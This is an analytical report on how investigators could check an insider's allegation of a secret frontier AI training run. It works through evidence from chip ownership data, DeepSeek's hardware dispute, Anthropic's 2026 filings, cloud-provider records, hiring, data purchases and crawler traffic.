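Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that 15.7 million (78%) of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to an owning company. Of the remainder, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share at just over 5%, which matches the 1.12 million.

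The same data show that ownership is becoming more concentrated. By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents.

The ownership breakdown ends with that quarter, but more recent sales figures suggest how much the totals have grown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents and twice the previous quarter's figure. It also reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock grew at that rate through 2026, it would now exceed 50 million H100-equivalents, and a 22% untraced share would be over 11 million.

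Chips that analysts can't trace to an owner are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI's "Other" group includes some companies, such as Tesla, whose holdings Epoch can estimate with confidence, and most of the rest may be owners too small for analysts to follow. Even when no public estimate assigns a chip to anyone, the seller and the cloud provider may know exactly who has it.

The traced chips probably matter more to the insider's allegation than the untraced ones, because a secret OpenAI run would most likely use rented chips that analysts already attribute to Microsoft or Oracle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company and does not cover their location. Chips can also be rented more than once, since Microsoft rents some from smaller cloud companies and then rents them out to its own customers.

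Even data that list a data center's user can mislead. Epoch AI's table of the largest data centers names SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user in rows dated September 2024 and February 2025, but Anthropic did not agree to rent the site until 2026. The table seems to show the current user beside historical dates, so someone checking an allegation about early 2025 could easily blame the wrong company.

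Chips built for one customer reveal more about who is using a site. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip, and a site full of those chips would point strongly to OpenAI. A supplier may also name the user in a filing. Broadcom stated in one that Anthropic would have access to about 3.5 GW of TPU capacity from 2027, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*.

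### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3, whose low reported cost surprised many people. According to its technical report, the training run used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

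The next month the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, and put its spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Many readers took the two sets of figures as rival answers to the same question, but they measured different things:

| | DeepSeek's figures | SemiAnalysis's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Those used for one run | Those available to the company for all purposes |
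| Cost | Notional rent for the hours of that run | Purchase of the servers |
| Earlier research and failed experiments | Excluded | Included, so far as they used the same servers |

The 50,000 figure also mixed very different chips. SemiAnalysis thought that about 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, with the rest mainly H20s, a much weaker chip for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's data give an H20 about 0.15 times the capacity of an H100:

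10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500 H100-equivalents

The estimated stock was therefore about 24 times the V3 cluster by number of chips, but only 12 times by computing capacity.

DeepSeek's account of the run is consistent with the compute V3 needed. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stated 2.788 million chip-hours would perform about 10^25 FLOP at full speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek's later R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 is V3 with further training, so V3 needed somewhat less. The stated hardware could therefore have done the work at an ordinary utilisation of 40% or below. This makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it, because a larger cluster could have done the same work in less time.

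In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that the additional training for R1 cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s. In the supplementary material, it acknowledged that it also owned older A100 chips and had used them in preparatory work. Both disclosures concern particular pieces of work, so they don't show how many chips DeepSeek had in total.

The hardware behind DeepSeek's newer models is less clear. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, which covers 4,000 popular models as of May 2026, notes that many reports say DeepSeek trains on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that the company has not said so in its model documentation.

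Delivery data could not have resolved the dispute. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 116,000 H800s sold in 2023, and the V3 cluster was less than 2% of that total. The estimates group Chinese customers together and leave out smuggled chips. They would probably miss any H100s that DeepSeek held in China, since US rules barred their export there. Epoch AI cites an estimate that over 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024, with significant uncertainty.

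An insider and a company could easily misunderstand each other in the same way. If the insider says that 50,000 chips are involved and the company replies that it used 2,000, an investigator should first check whether they are talking about the same run.

### Whether hardware shows its purpose

Some chips are much better suited to inference than to training. Running a model requires memory for its parameters, at one or two bytes each, and for the conversations in progress. Training also requires memory for the corrections and running averages used to adjust the parameters, which commonly brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. A chip with little memory is therefore hard to use for training. The Groq 3 LPU, an inference processor, is a current example. Dilmegani's *Top 30+ AI Chip Makers* lists it in Nvidia's 2026 line-up.

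Most AI chips can't be classed clearly as training or inference chips. Epoch AI describes Google's v4, v5e and v6e TPUs as optimised for inference and the v5p and v7 as focused on training. But Google trained its first Gemini models on v4 and v5e chips, according to its technical report, and it introduced the v7 as a chip for "the age of inference". The labels describe what a chip does most economically, but companies often use whatever chips they have.

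The newest products are no easier to classify as training or inference chips. Broadcom began production shipments of Google's TPU 8i in 2026. In the v4 generation, the letter "i" marked an inference-only chip, but Broadcom's chief executive compares the 8i's performance with that of Nvidia's Vera Rubin, a general accelerator that can do both.

If a company had bought only specialised inference chips, that would count against an allegation that it used them for pretraining. It would count less strongly against an allegation of reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference. A purchase of general accelerators has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a company would buy them for either training or inference.

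Networking is a more promising sign. Inference needs fast links only among the tens or hundreds of chips that run each copy of a large model, whereas pretraining needs them across the whole cluster. If a network has three layers of switches and no bottlenecks, each chip needs matching capacity at every layer:

100,000 chips × 3 layers = 300,000 links

Many of these links would be optical, with a transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. A site with these links can run one job across all its chips, whereas a site used only for inference could operate with much less networking.

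This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A cloud company has good reason to build the full network so that it can rent the site to customers who train models. Fast links within a rack are even weaker evidence, because most Blackwell chips come in racks that link 72 of them, whatever the buyer plans to use them for. Slower links don't rule out training, as V3 showed.

Networking records for a particular site are also hard to obtain. Networking makes up roughly 15–20% of Nvidia's data center revenue, but the company's accounts don't break it down by site, so an investigator would probably need a purchase order or a network plan.

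Storage is even less useful as evidence. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments), which is around 60 terabytes of text at about four bytes per token. A saved copy of a trillion-parameter training job might take another 16 terabytes. Even with many saved copies, these are small amounts for a large data center. Inference can require a lot of storage because long conversations may overflow the chips' own memory into ordinary memory and solid-state drives, as SemiAnalysis describes.

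### Verifying where a chip is

If chips could report their own location, an outsider would not need to infer it from sales. One method uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the time taken. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time / 2

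If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away. Indirect routes and slow equipment make the chip seem farther away than it is, so the delay gives only a maximum distance. Timing replies to several servers can narrow the area, perhaps to a country or region, but is unlikely to identify a building.

Lawmakers and companies have pursued location verification for AI chips mainly to enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built software for this that customers could choose to install. Both were meant to detect chips in the wrong country, so they would not flag a company running an undisclosed model in its usual data center.

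Seven of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a registry of chip locations. The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A complete registry would make it much easier to identify sites that could support an alleged run, but inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

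### From delivery to use

A delivered chip may not be in use for months. Nvidia can record a sale when a server maker receives the chips, and the finished servers must then be shipped to the data center and installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a total delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it took only weeks.

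Across the industry, the delay means that many of the chips sold are not yet in use. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were operating if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. An investigator who saw a large delivery in March could not tell whether the chips went into use in May or September, a range longer than a training run that might last 90 days.

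Delivery records are more useful for ruling out dates that are too early. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that Nvidia had recently started shipping its Rubin chips but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. If an insider said that a frontier run on Rubin chips had finished in June, the lack of recorded sales would be strong evidence that at least the chip or the date was wrong.

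They can also rule out runs that are too large. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, could perform:

1.74 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 s ≈ 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP

Training with 8-bit numbers could at most double this, so an allegation that OpenAI had completed a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in that quarter would be very hard to believe. Chip deliveries limit what a company could have trained, but they seldom show what it did train. Here, the deliveries are compatible with the much smaller example run, but equally compatible with OpenAI having spent the whole quarter on customers, experiments and models it had already announced.

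## Cloud contracts, company accounts and unexplained computing capacity

Rental contracts and accounts are more direct evidence of the alleged run than chip deliveries, because they show how much computing a named developer has agreed to buy and has paid for. An analyst can subtract the computing that customers and ordinary research need and treat the remainder as a possible secret run, but the public figures are precise enough for this only if the run takes up a large part of the company's capacity. Cloud providers' own records are much more informative.

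### How rented capacity appears in public records

A developer can rent chips for a few months or reserve them for years, usually at a lower price. It tells the provider how many chips it wants, of what type and for how long, and the provider sets them aside. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer must pay for a minimum amount even if it leaves the chips idle, so payment shows that the chips were available but not that anyone used them.

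A supplier's securities filing may reveal a contract before the customer's filing does. In a May 2026 prospectus quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2. Either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. In the same passage, SpaceX stated that Grok 5 "is currently being trained" at Colossus 2. Filings rarely link a training run to a site so directly, but SpaceX was describing a run it was willing to make public.

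At that rate the contract would be worth about $45 billion over three years. By October, further deals had brought the total, including the May agreement, to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). An investigator still relying on the May prospectus would have missed more than half of that commitment.

The largest contracts can be harder to see than smaller ones. Cape Fear Advisors note in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic's deals with Google and Amazon appear in those suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals, such as Google's cloud backlog, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned. Anthropic's prospectus later disclosed a hosting commitment to Google of at least $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile on the investor research site Sacra.

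Companies may also have to disclose that they depend heavily on one customer. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia said that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. The disclosure suggests that OpenAI uses a great many Nvidia chips, but "meaningful" is too vague to estimate how many.

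Debt documents can link a user to a type of chip and a list of states, which satellite images rarely do. *Anthropic's S-1*, a June 2026 analysis by the investor site Augment, describes a reported $36 billion debt deal in which a company set up for the purpose would buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. The data centers were reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. At the time, nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

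Developers disclose some of their computing capacity when they raise money. In a funding statement published by GIC, a Singaporean investor in the company, Anthropic listed agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom. The company also called Amazon's cloud business its primary "training partner". That would help an investigator decide where to look first, although Amazon also runs Anthropic's models for customers.

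### Anthropic's autumn 2026 filings

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, on October 26. An amendment on November 2 added accounts up to September 30 and put future purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about half of the total falls after 2030 and only $69.8 billion, about 8%, is due in the 12 months after September 30. It also reports that $213.8 billion is for arrangements that include termination rights or must meet conditions before they begin.

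The total also depends on what the analyst includes. Forlini took a figure of $542–567 billion from the October filing, and a further amendment on November 10 raised the November figure to $900.9 billion, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Much of the increase of over $300 billion between the October and November reports probably comes from what was counted rather than from new contracts signed within a week, since the later total includes leases that have not started and agreements made after September 30.

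Past spending is better evidence of what the company was running. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from about $5.6 billion in the second and $3.4 billion in the first. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) compares this with $433 million in 2023. According to Sacra, about $5 billion of the third-quarter spending went on short-term computing at higher prices.

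An investigator might expect a secret run to start with a sudden rush to rent expensive chips for a few months. Spending on computing also rose by about 78%, compared with 47% for revenue. If it had risen at the same rate as revenue, it would have been about $1.7 billion lower. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the example run of 100,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $650 million, so the extra spending could have paid for two or three such runs.

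But higher prices could explain all of it. If the short-term computing cost 52% more than Anthropic's usual rate, the premium would be $1.7 billion. Price cuts on Anthropic's own models also reduced revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next, so customers' use probably grew faster than revenue. The spending figures are therefore very weak evidence of an additional run.

The net loss is even more misleading. EconoTimes reports that $21.9 billion of the quarter's $23.3 billion loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financial instruments. The operating loss was $567 million. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) instead attributes the net loss largely to computing costs, which would suggest far more computing than the expense line shows.

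The filings are much less informative about how computing is split between training and inference. Anthropic describes its computing investments as supporting research, model development, customer demand and its own use of its Claude models. Sacra notes that the computing expense includes more than the cost of serving customers, so comparing it with revenue does not give a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service). Neither Sacra nor EconoTimes gives separate third-quarter figures for training and inference. Anthropic could have moved $650 million of computing from one to the other without changing the total.

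### The split between research and customers

The best-known estimate of this split is Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Press reports put training at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research at $1 billion, but the research figure spread the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion, which brings the total for research and training to $5 billion. Assuming three years would have brought it to $6 billion. The reports came from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so the figures were partly projections.

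The share for final training runs is harder to estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give a cost of $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but outsiders were this uncertain even about a model that OpenAI had released.

Newer figures exist, but the most recent ones with a split are for 2025:

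| Company and period | Research and development | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion (projected) | about $7.3 billion (remainder) | 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $18.8 billion for both | | Unknown |

The OpenAI figures for 2025 combine a projection cited by Epoch AI with reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion. For Anthropic, Epoch AI took the training figure from a press report and calculated the inference figure from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%.

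If research accounted for between 40% and 60% of Anthropic's computing spending in the third quarter of 2026, it cost between $3.9 billion and $5.9 billion. The $2 billion difference would cover the cost of the example run three times.

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, and their prospectuses gave detailed spending by category. Epoch AI used these figures to compare spending on research computing with the estimated cost of final training runs. It had expected companies that learn from the leaders to need fewer experiments and so to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fitted this pattern, but Z.ai did not. OpenAI is the only other case, so investigators still have no reliable normal ratio to help them spot an unusual one.

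### Subtracting the known uses

The calculation an analyst would attempt is simple:

unexplained capacity = usable capacity − capacity serving customers − normal research

Analysts can estimate usable capacity from power or from cloud spending. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's two methods give similar estimates of 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents. For the end of 2024 they give 384,000 and 506,000, a difference larger than the whole example run. Anthropic's capacity is harder to estimate. Its power figure for 2025 comes from an investor memo by OpenAI, a competitor. In the memo, Anthropic's capacity was about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but its reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year might explain the gap.

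The capacity serving customers can be estimated from revenue:

chips serving customers = revenue × (1 − gross margin) / (price per chip-hour × hours)

Anthropic's 2025 figures and a price of $2 per chip-hour give an average of about 154,000 H100-equivalents:

$4.5 billion × 0.6 / ($2 × 8,760) ≈ 154,000

A gross margin of 50% would give 128,000, and a price of $1.50 would give 205,000. The analyst must also decide whether to include chips that cloud companies use to sell access to the developer's models. Epoch AI estimates that this choice can change a developer's total by around 10–25%.

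Another method starts from tokens:

chips serving customers = tokens per second / tokens per second per chip

Few outsiders know how many tokens a company processes, so they may have to estimate the number from revenue and prices. A million output tokens cost $10 on Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and $50 on its Fable 5.1, so $1 billion of output revenue could represent 100 trillion tokens or 20 trillion, depending on the model. Discounts for batch work and repeated inputs add further uncertainty. The number of tokens a chip can produce depends on the size of the model, which companies seldom publish.

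Normal research is the weakest term in the subtraction. An analyst could estimate it from past spending, but OpenAI's research computing grew by about 80% from 2024 to 2025. More importantly, a company's research spending normally includes its training runs, announced or not. If the insider is right, the figure the analyst subtracts may already include the alleged run. The analyst needs to know what the company would have spent without the run, and no public record contains that.

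### A test with numbers

Suppose an analyst estimates that a company has 1 million H100-equivalents, of which 500,000 are used to serve customers and 400,000 for normal research. These invented numbers leave 100,000 unexplained, exactly enough for the example run.

If the capacity estimate is accurate only within a factor of 1.4, the factor that Epoch AI gives for its power estimates, the true capacity could be anywhere from about 714,000 to 1.4 million. That range is nearly seven times as wide as the run. Suppose also that the customer estimate could be wrong by 125,000 in either direction, and the research estimate by 80,000. If the three errors are independent, they combine as follows:

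upward: √(400,000² + 125,000² + 80,000²) ≈ 427,000

downward: √(286,000² + 125,000² + 80,000²) ≈ 322,000

The unexplained capacity is then between −222,000 and 527,000. Capacity can't be negative, so the lower figure means only that the result is compatible with no unexplained capacity.

If these are 80% ranges, a result of exactly 100,000 would be only about 1.06 times as probable with the secret run as without it. If the run used 500,000 chips, half the company's total, a result of exactly 500,000 would be about 4 times as probable with the run as without it. That would be useful evidence, provided the analyst had somehow kept the run's chips out of the research term.

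Adding up many sites can reduce the error, but only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose the company has ten sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with an error of roughly 34,000:

independent errors: √10 × 34,000 ≈ 108,000

the same error at every site: 10 × 34,000 = 340,000

Even in the better case, the error is as large as the example run. Miscounting the fans at one site or misdating one building is probably independent of mistakes elsewhere, but a wrong assumption about power per chip, or about the delay between sale and installation, would push every estimate in the same direction. Averaging also helps less if one very large site dominates the total, and it can't correct for a site the analyst missed.

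A shared error of this kind could affect OpenAI's power disclosures. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that they refer to whole facilities rather than to IT power. In that case, the true IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, regardless of how many sites the total covers.

Shared errors matter less when an analyst compares the same company at two dates. If the assumed power per chip is 20% too high in both quarters, the percentage growth is still correct. A sharp increase is therefore easier to measure than an absolute surplus. The analyst still has to explain the increase, because a change in prices can easily look like a change in computing, as in Anthropic's third quarter.

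### Reinforcement learning and internal use

The subtraction works only if inference serves customers and research is something else. In reinforcement learning, however, the model generates its practice attempts by inference. An analyst who estimates inference from revenue would leave those attempts out, since no customer paid for them, while one who looks at what the chips are doing might include them. Their estimates could differ by almost the whole size of a reinforcement-learning run, even if their arithmetic is correct.

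Companies also use their own models heavily. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a 90-day training run. This use takes up capacity without producing revenue or training a model, so it could look like an unexplained surplus in the subtraction.

Internal use may become a large share of an AI company's computing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the leading company would use 5–10% of its computing to run AI systems that do research and another 20% to generate synthetic training data. Both involve running models, but not for outside customers. If these forecasts are even roughly right, the computing not explained by customer use would normally be larger than the amount many training runs need.

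Computing can also move between categories quickly. When a new image feature brought ChatGPT a surge of users in March 2025, OpenAI borrowed computing from its research division to serve them, according to UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*. It could move chips back to research when demand fell, and annual accounts would show only the average for the year.

### What a cloud provider can observe

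A cloud provider doesn't need to infer a customer's computing from its revenue, because it has records of the machines. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, summarise what providers already collect. The last column gives the bearing of each record on an insider's allegation:

| Record | Do providers have it? | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
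| Customer and billing details | Yes | Who rented the chips |
| Hardware requested and length of use | Yes | Cluster size and the longest possible run |
| Network traffic between servers | Yes | Whether the chips worked together |
| Data entering and leaving | Yes | Whether the cluster was serving outside users |
| Energy use | Yes | Roughly how busy it was |
| Chip and memory utilisation | Some do | How hard the chips were working, and in what pattern |
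| Code, training data and settings | No | Which model it was |

A cloud provider's records would be strong evidence of training if they showed 100,000 chips working for 90 days with heavy traffic among them and very little to the outside, because a cluster serving customers constantly receives requests and sends answers. Such records would be much better evidence than anything in a securities filing, but the provider would still need information from the developer to identify the model.

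These records have gaps. A customer that reserves a whole site for several years may run many jobs on it, and the rental period would then not show when each one started. Anthropic rents from several providers and has built software that assigns work among their different chips, so no single provider sees all of its work. Google and SpaceX develop models in data centers that they own, so there may be no outside company with records of their own runs.

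Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, according to Forlini. The company is now leasing data centers through a programme called Anthropic Direct, partly to depend less on these competitors. If the programme grows as planned, cloud companies will hold records of a smaller share of Anthropic's computing.

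### Recognising one run across several accounts

A large training run may appear in cloud records as several smaller workloads, under more than one account or provider. Seferis and Fist propose a way to recognise that they belong together:

1. Compare each workload's total computing, speed and server-to-server bandwidth with three thresholds. A workload above all three counts as training, and one above only some of them as potential training.
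2. Add up the flagged workloads that ran one after another.
3. Add up those that ran at the same time and exchanged large amounts of data.
4. Combine both groups, and ask for an inspection if any of these sums exceeds a limit on total computing or speed.

The threshold for a single workload has to be well below the limit for a whole run, because a run can be split into smaller workloads. For a reporting limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a workload threshold of about 10^24. Providers would also have to share reports with one another or with a central body to link workloads across providers, which so far happens only in part. Seferis and Fist conclude that deliberate attempts to avoid recognition would usually still trigger an inspection, though advances in training methods could weaken the approach.

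They support their conclusion with argument rather than experiments, and did not test the method on real cloud records or measure its false-alarm rate. They deliberately accept more false alarms to avoid missing a run. This trade-off is reasonable for a regulator who can inspect a handful of customers, but less helpful for checking an allegation against a company already known to be training large models.

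Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit low enough that a frontier model would take at least three years to train without exceeding it. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is about 10^18 FLOP/s, which some 2,600 H100s reach at 40% utilisation. OpenAI or Anthropic would exceed this every day just by serving users. An alarm would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for either company, but it could be very informative about a cloud customer not known to work at that scale.

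## Hiring, data purchases, web crawling and silence

A cloud provider's records can show that a customer is probably training a model, but not which one. A model's designers and training data are more closely tied to what kind of model it is, and a company gets some of both from outside. Hiring leaves many public traces, but an AI company hires much the same people whether or not it has a secret training run. Data purchases are more specific to training, though outsiders see fewer of them.

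### Hiring records

| Record | Usual delay | Detail available | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisement | Days, but months before the new employee is productive | Team, skills, location, often pay | Growth, replacing leavers, adverts left open |
| Professional profile | Weeks or months after a move, if the person updates it | Employers, dates, job titles | Ordinary career moves |
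| US work-visa disclosure | Up to several months | Employer, job title, workplace address, pay | Renewals, office moves, applications that lead to no hire |
| Staff transfer within a company | Often never public | Perhaps a changed title or location | Reorganisation, work on an announced product |
| Contractor recruitment | Days | Subject, qualifications, hourly pay | Testing or improving a model already on sale |

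Visa records are the most systematic source. Before a US employer can bring in a skilled worker on an H-1B visa, it must file an application stating the job, pay and place of work. It can file no more than six months before the job starts, and the Department of Labor publishes the applications every quarter. Several filings for network engineers near a new data center might help show which company uses it, which satellite images rarely show. But the records don't name the project, and researchers can manage a training run from an office far from the chips.

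Employee profiles can be vague about what someone works on. OpenAI and Anthropic both give many researchers and engineers the title "member of technical staff", which doesn't show whether they work on a secret model or a billing system.

A company may not need to hire anyone for the run. *Article IX*, a draft treaty article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, who then headed Amazon's AGI research lab. Luan thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the very expensive computing needed to build a frontier model. A leading AI company could move a team of such people from one model to the next without advertising any jobs.

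There seems to be no documented case in which hiring records alone exposed an AI training run. Apple's car project is probably the best comparison. In February 2015 the electric-vehicle battery maker A123 Systems sued Apple for hiring away its engineers and alleged that Apple was building a large battery division. Reporters who searched LinkedIn found many Apple employees who had come from carmakers and their suppliers. Apple was in fact working on a car that it had not announced.

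The hiring evidence was much less useful for predicting what would happen next. The Wall Street Journal, which also had sources inside the company, reported in September 2015 that Apple aimed to ship the car in 2019. Apple ended the project in 2024 without shipping one.

The inference worked because a phone maker had little ordinary use for car-battery engineers. OpenAI always has a use for people who can train large models, so a job advert for one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same advert would be more informative from a company that had never trained a large model, though it would suggest a new programme rather than a run already in progress.

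### Data bought for training

Data collection may distinguish training from inference better than hiring does, because a company can serve customers for years without buying any new training data. Training and inference both need engineers who can keep a large cluster running, but a set of graded practice problems is useful mainly for improving or testing a model. A large data order is therefore reasonable evidence of training in general, but weaker evidence of one particular run, because the company can store the data and use it for several models.

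Licensing deals with publishers are the easiest purchases to observe. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) counts more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Sellers sometimes disclose the value. Reddit's 2024 prospectus listed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total. Those contracts lasted two to three years, long enough to cover several models. Many publishers' agreements also let the AI company display articles in its answers, which doesn't require training.

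Other large purchases stay hidden for longer. In February 2024 Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to obtain books on a huge scale. It then bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, and had them cut up and scanned. A federal judge described the programme in a copyright ruling in June 2025, about 16 months after the hire. Someone who noticed the hire in 2024 could reasonably have guessed that Anthropic was seeking books, but not which Claude model would be trained on them.

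Orders for expert-written tasks are more specific. An AI company or its contractor pays doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write difficult problems with answers or marking schemes. It may also order training environments, which are simulated workplaces or software where a model attempts a task and a program checks the result. Both are used for reinforcement learning. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had engaged more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial models.

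An order like that identifies a skill the company wants its model to learn, which an electricity bill can't do. It is also cheap. If 100 bankers each worked ten hours a week for 13 weeks, their pay would come to:

100 × 10 × 13 × $150 = $1.95 million

That is about 0.3% of the example run's $650 million cost, so it would not stand out in the company's accounts. An investigator would be more likely to learn of it from the recruitment adverts or the bankers.

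This evidence is most useful for testing a detail that an insider has already given. Suppose the insider says the secret model is being trained to design chips, and an investigator then finds that contractors were recruiting chip designers three months earlier. If the chance of finding this is 60% when the allegation is true and 15% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4. These numbers are invented, and the second could be much higher, because AI companies now order tasks in many professions at once. The adverts often leave out the client's name, and the tasks may be for another round of reinforcement learning on a model already on sale.

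### Crawler traffic

AI companies also collect data with crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their contents. Cloudflare can observe much of this traffic because more than 20% of the web uses its network, which sits between websites and their visitors. It publishes statistics on the crawlers' purposes. *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, distinguishes three relevant purposes: collecting pages to train or fine-tune a model, building an index for later searches, and fetching a page in response to a user's request.

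The latest figures, for November 2026, come from Elbeyoglu (2026) in *Monthly AI Crawler Report*. The June column comes from TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which also draws on Cloudflare's data.

| Purpose | January 2026 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 43.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% |
| Mixed | 50.8% | 39.0% | 42.3% |
| Search | 2.6% | 5.0% | 11.6% |
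| User request | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Undeclared | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

These are shares of requests, so a purpose can lose share while its traffic grows. Cloudflare also does not observe what happens to a page after a crawler copies it. It assigns purposes using information from the crawlers' operators and other industry sources, according to Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025). A request labelled "training" therefore comes from a crawler known to gather training data, but the page may never be used to train a model.

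Cloudflare also relabelled the series twice in three months, according to TechnologyChecker. The training share for August 2026 was 40.2% when first published and 48.3% when TechnologyChecker retrieved it again in October. An analyst who compared the old August figure with the new September figure of 44.0% would have seen the training share rise by about four points, when under consistent labels it fell by about four.

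Longer comparisons have the same problem. Weiss and colleagues report that training's share of crawler requests rose from 22% in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026. With the October labels, it rose only from 33% in the second quarter of 2025 to 50% in the second quarter of 2026.

Some of the most important companies run crawlers that serve both search and training. Lee and Becker put Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot in this mixed category. By Elbeyoglu's count, Googlebot alone made 26.3% of AI-bot requests in November. Google would run it every day to keep its search engine current even if the company never trained another model, so Googlebot's traffic is almost useless for checking an allegation that Google has an undisclosed training run.

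OpenAI and Anthropic run separate crawlers for training, but crawler activity doesn't show when a run took place either. Training accounted for more than 40% of AI crawling in every month from January to November 2026. Cloudflare described the training traffic of July 2025 as erratic, with no clear cycle, whereas fetches for ChatGPT users rose and fell daily. A company can gather pages continually, filter them for months and train on an archive, so a burst of crawling may come long before a run or be unrelated to one.

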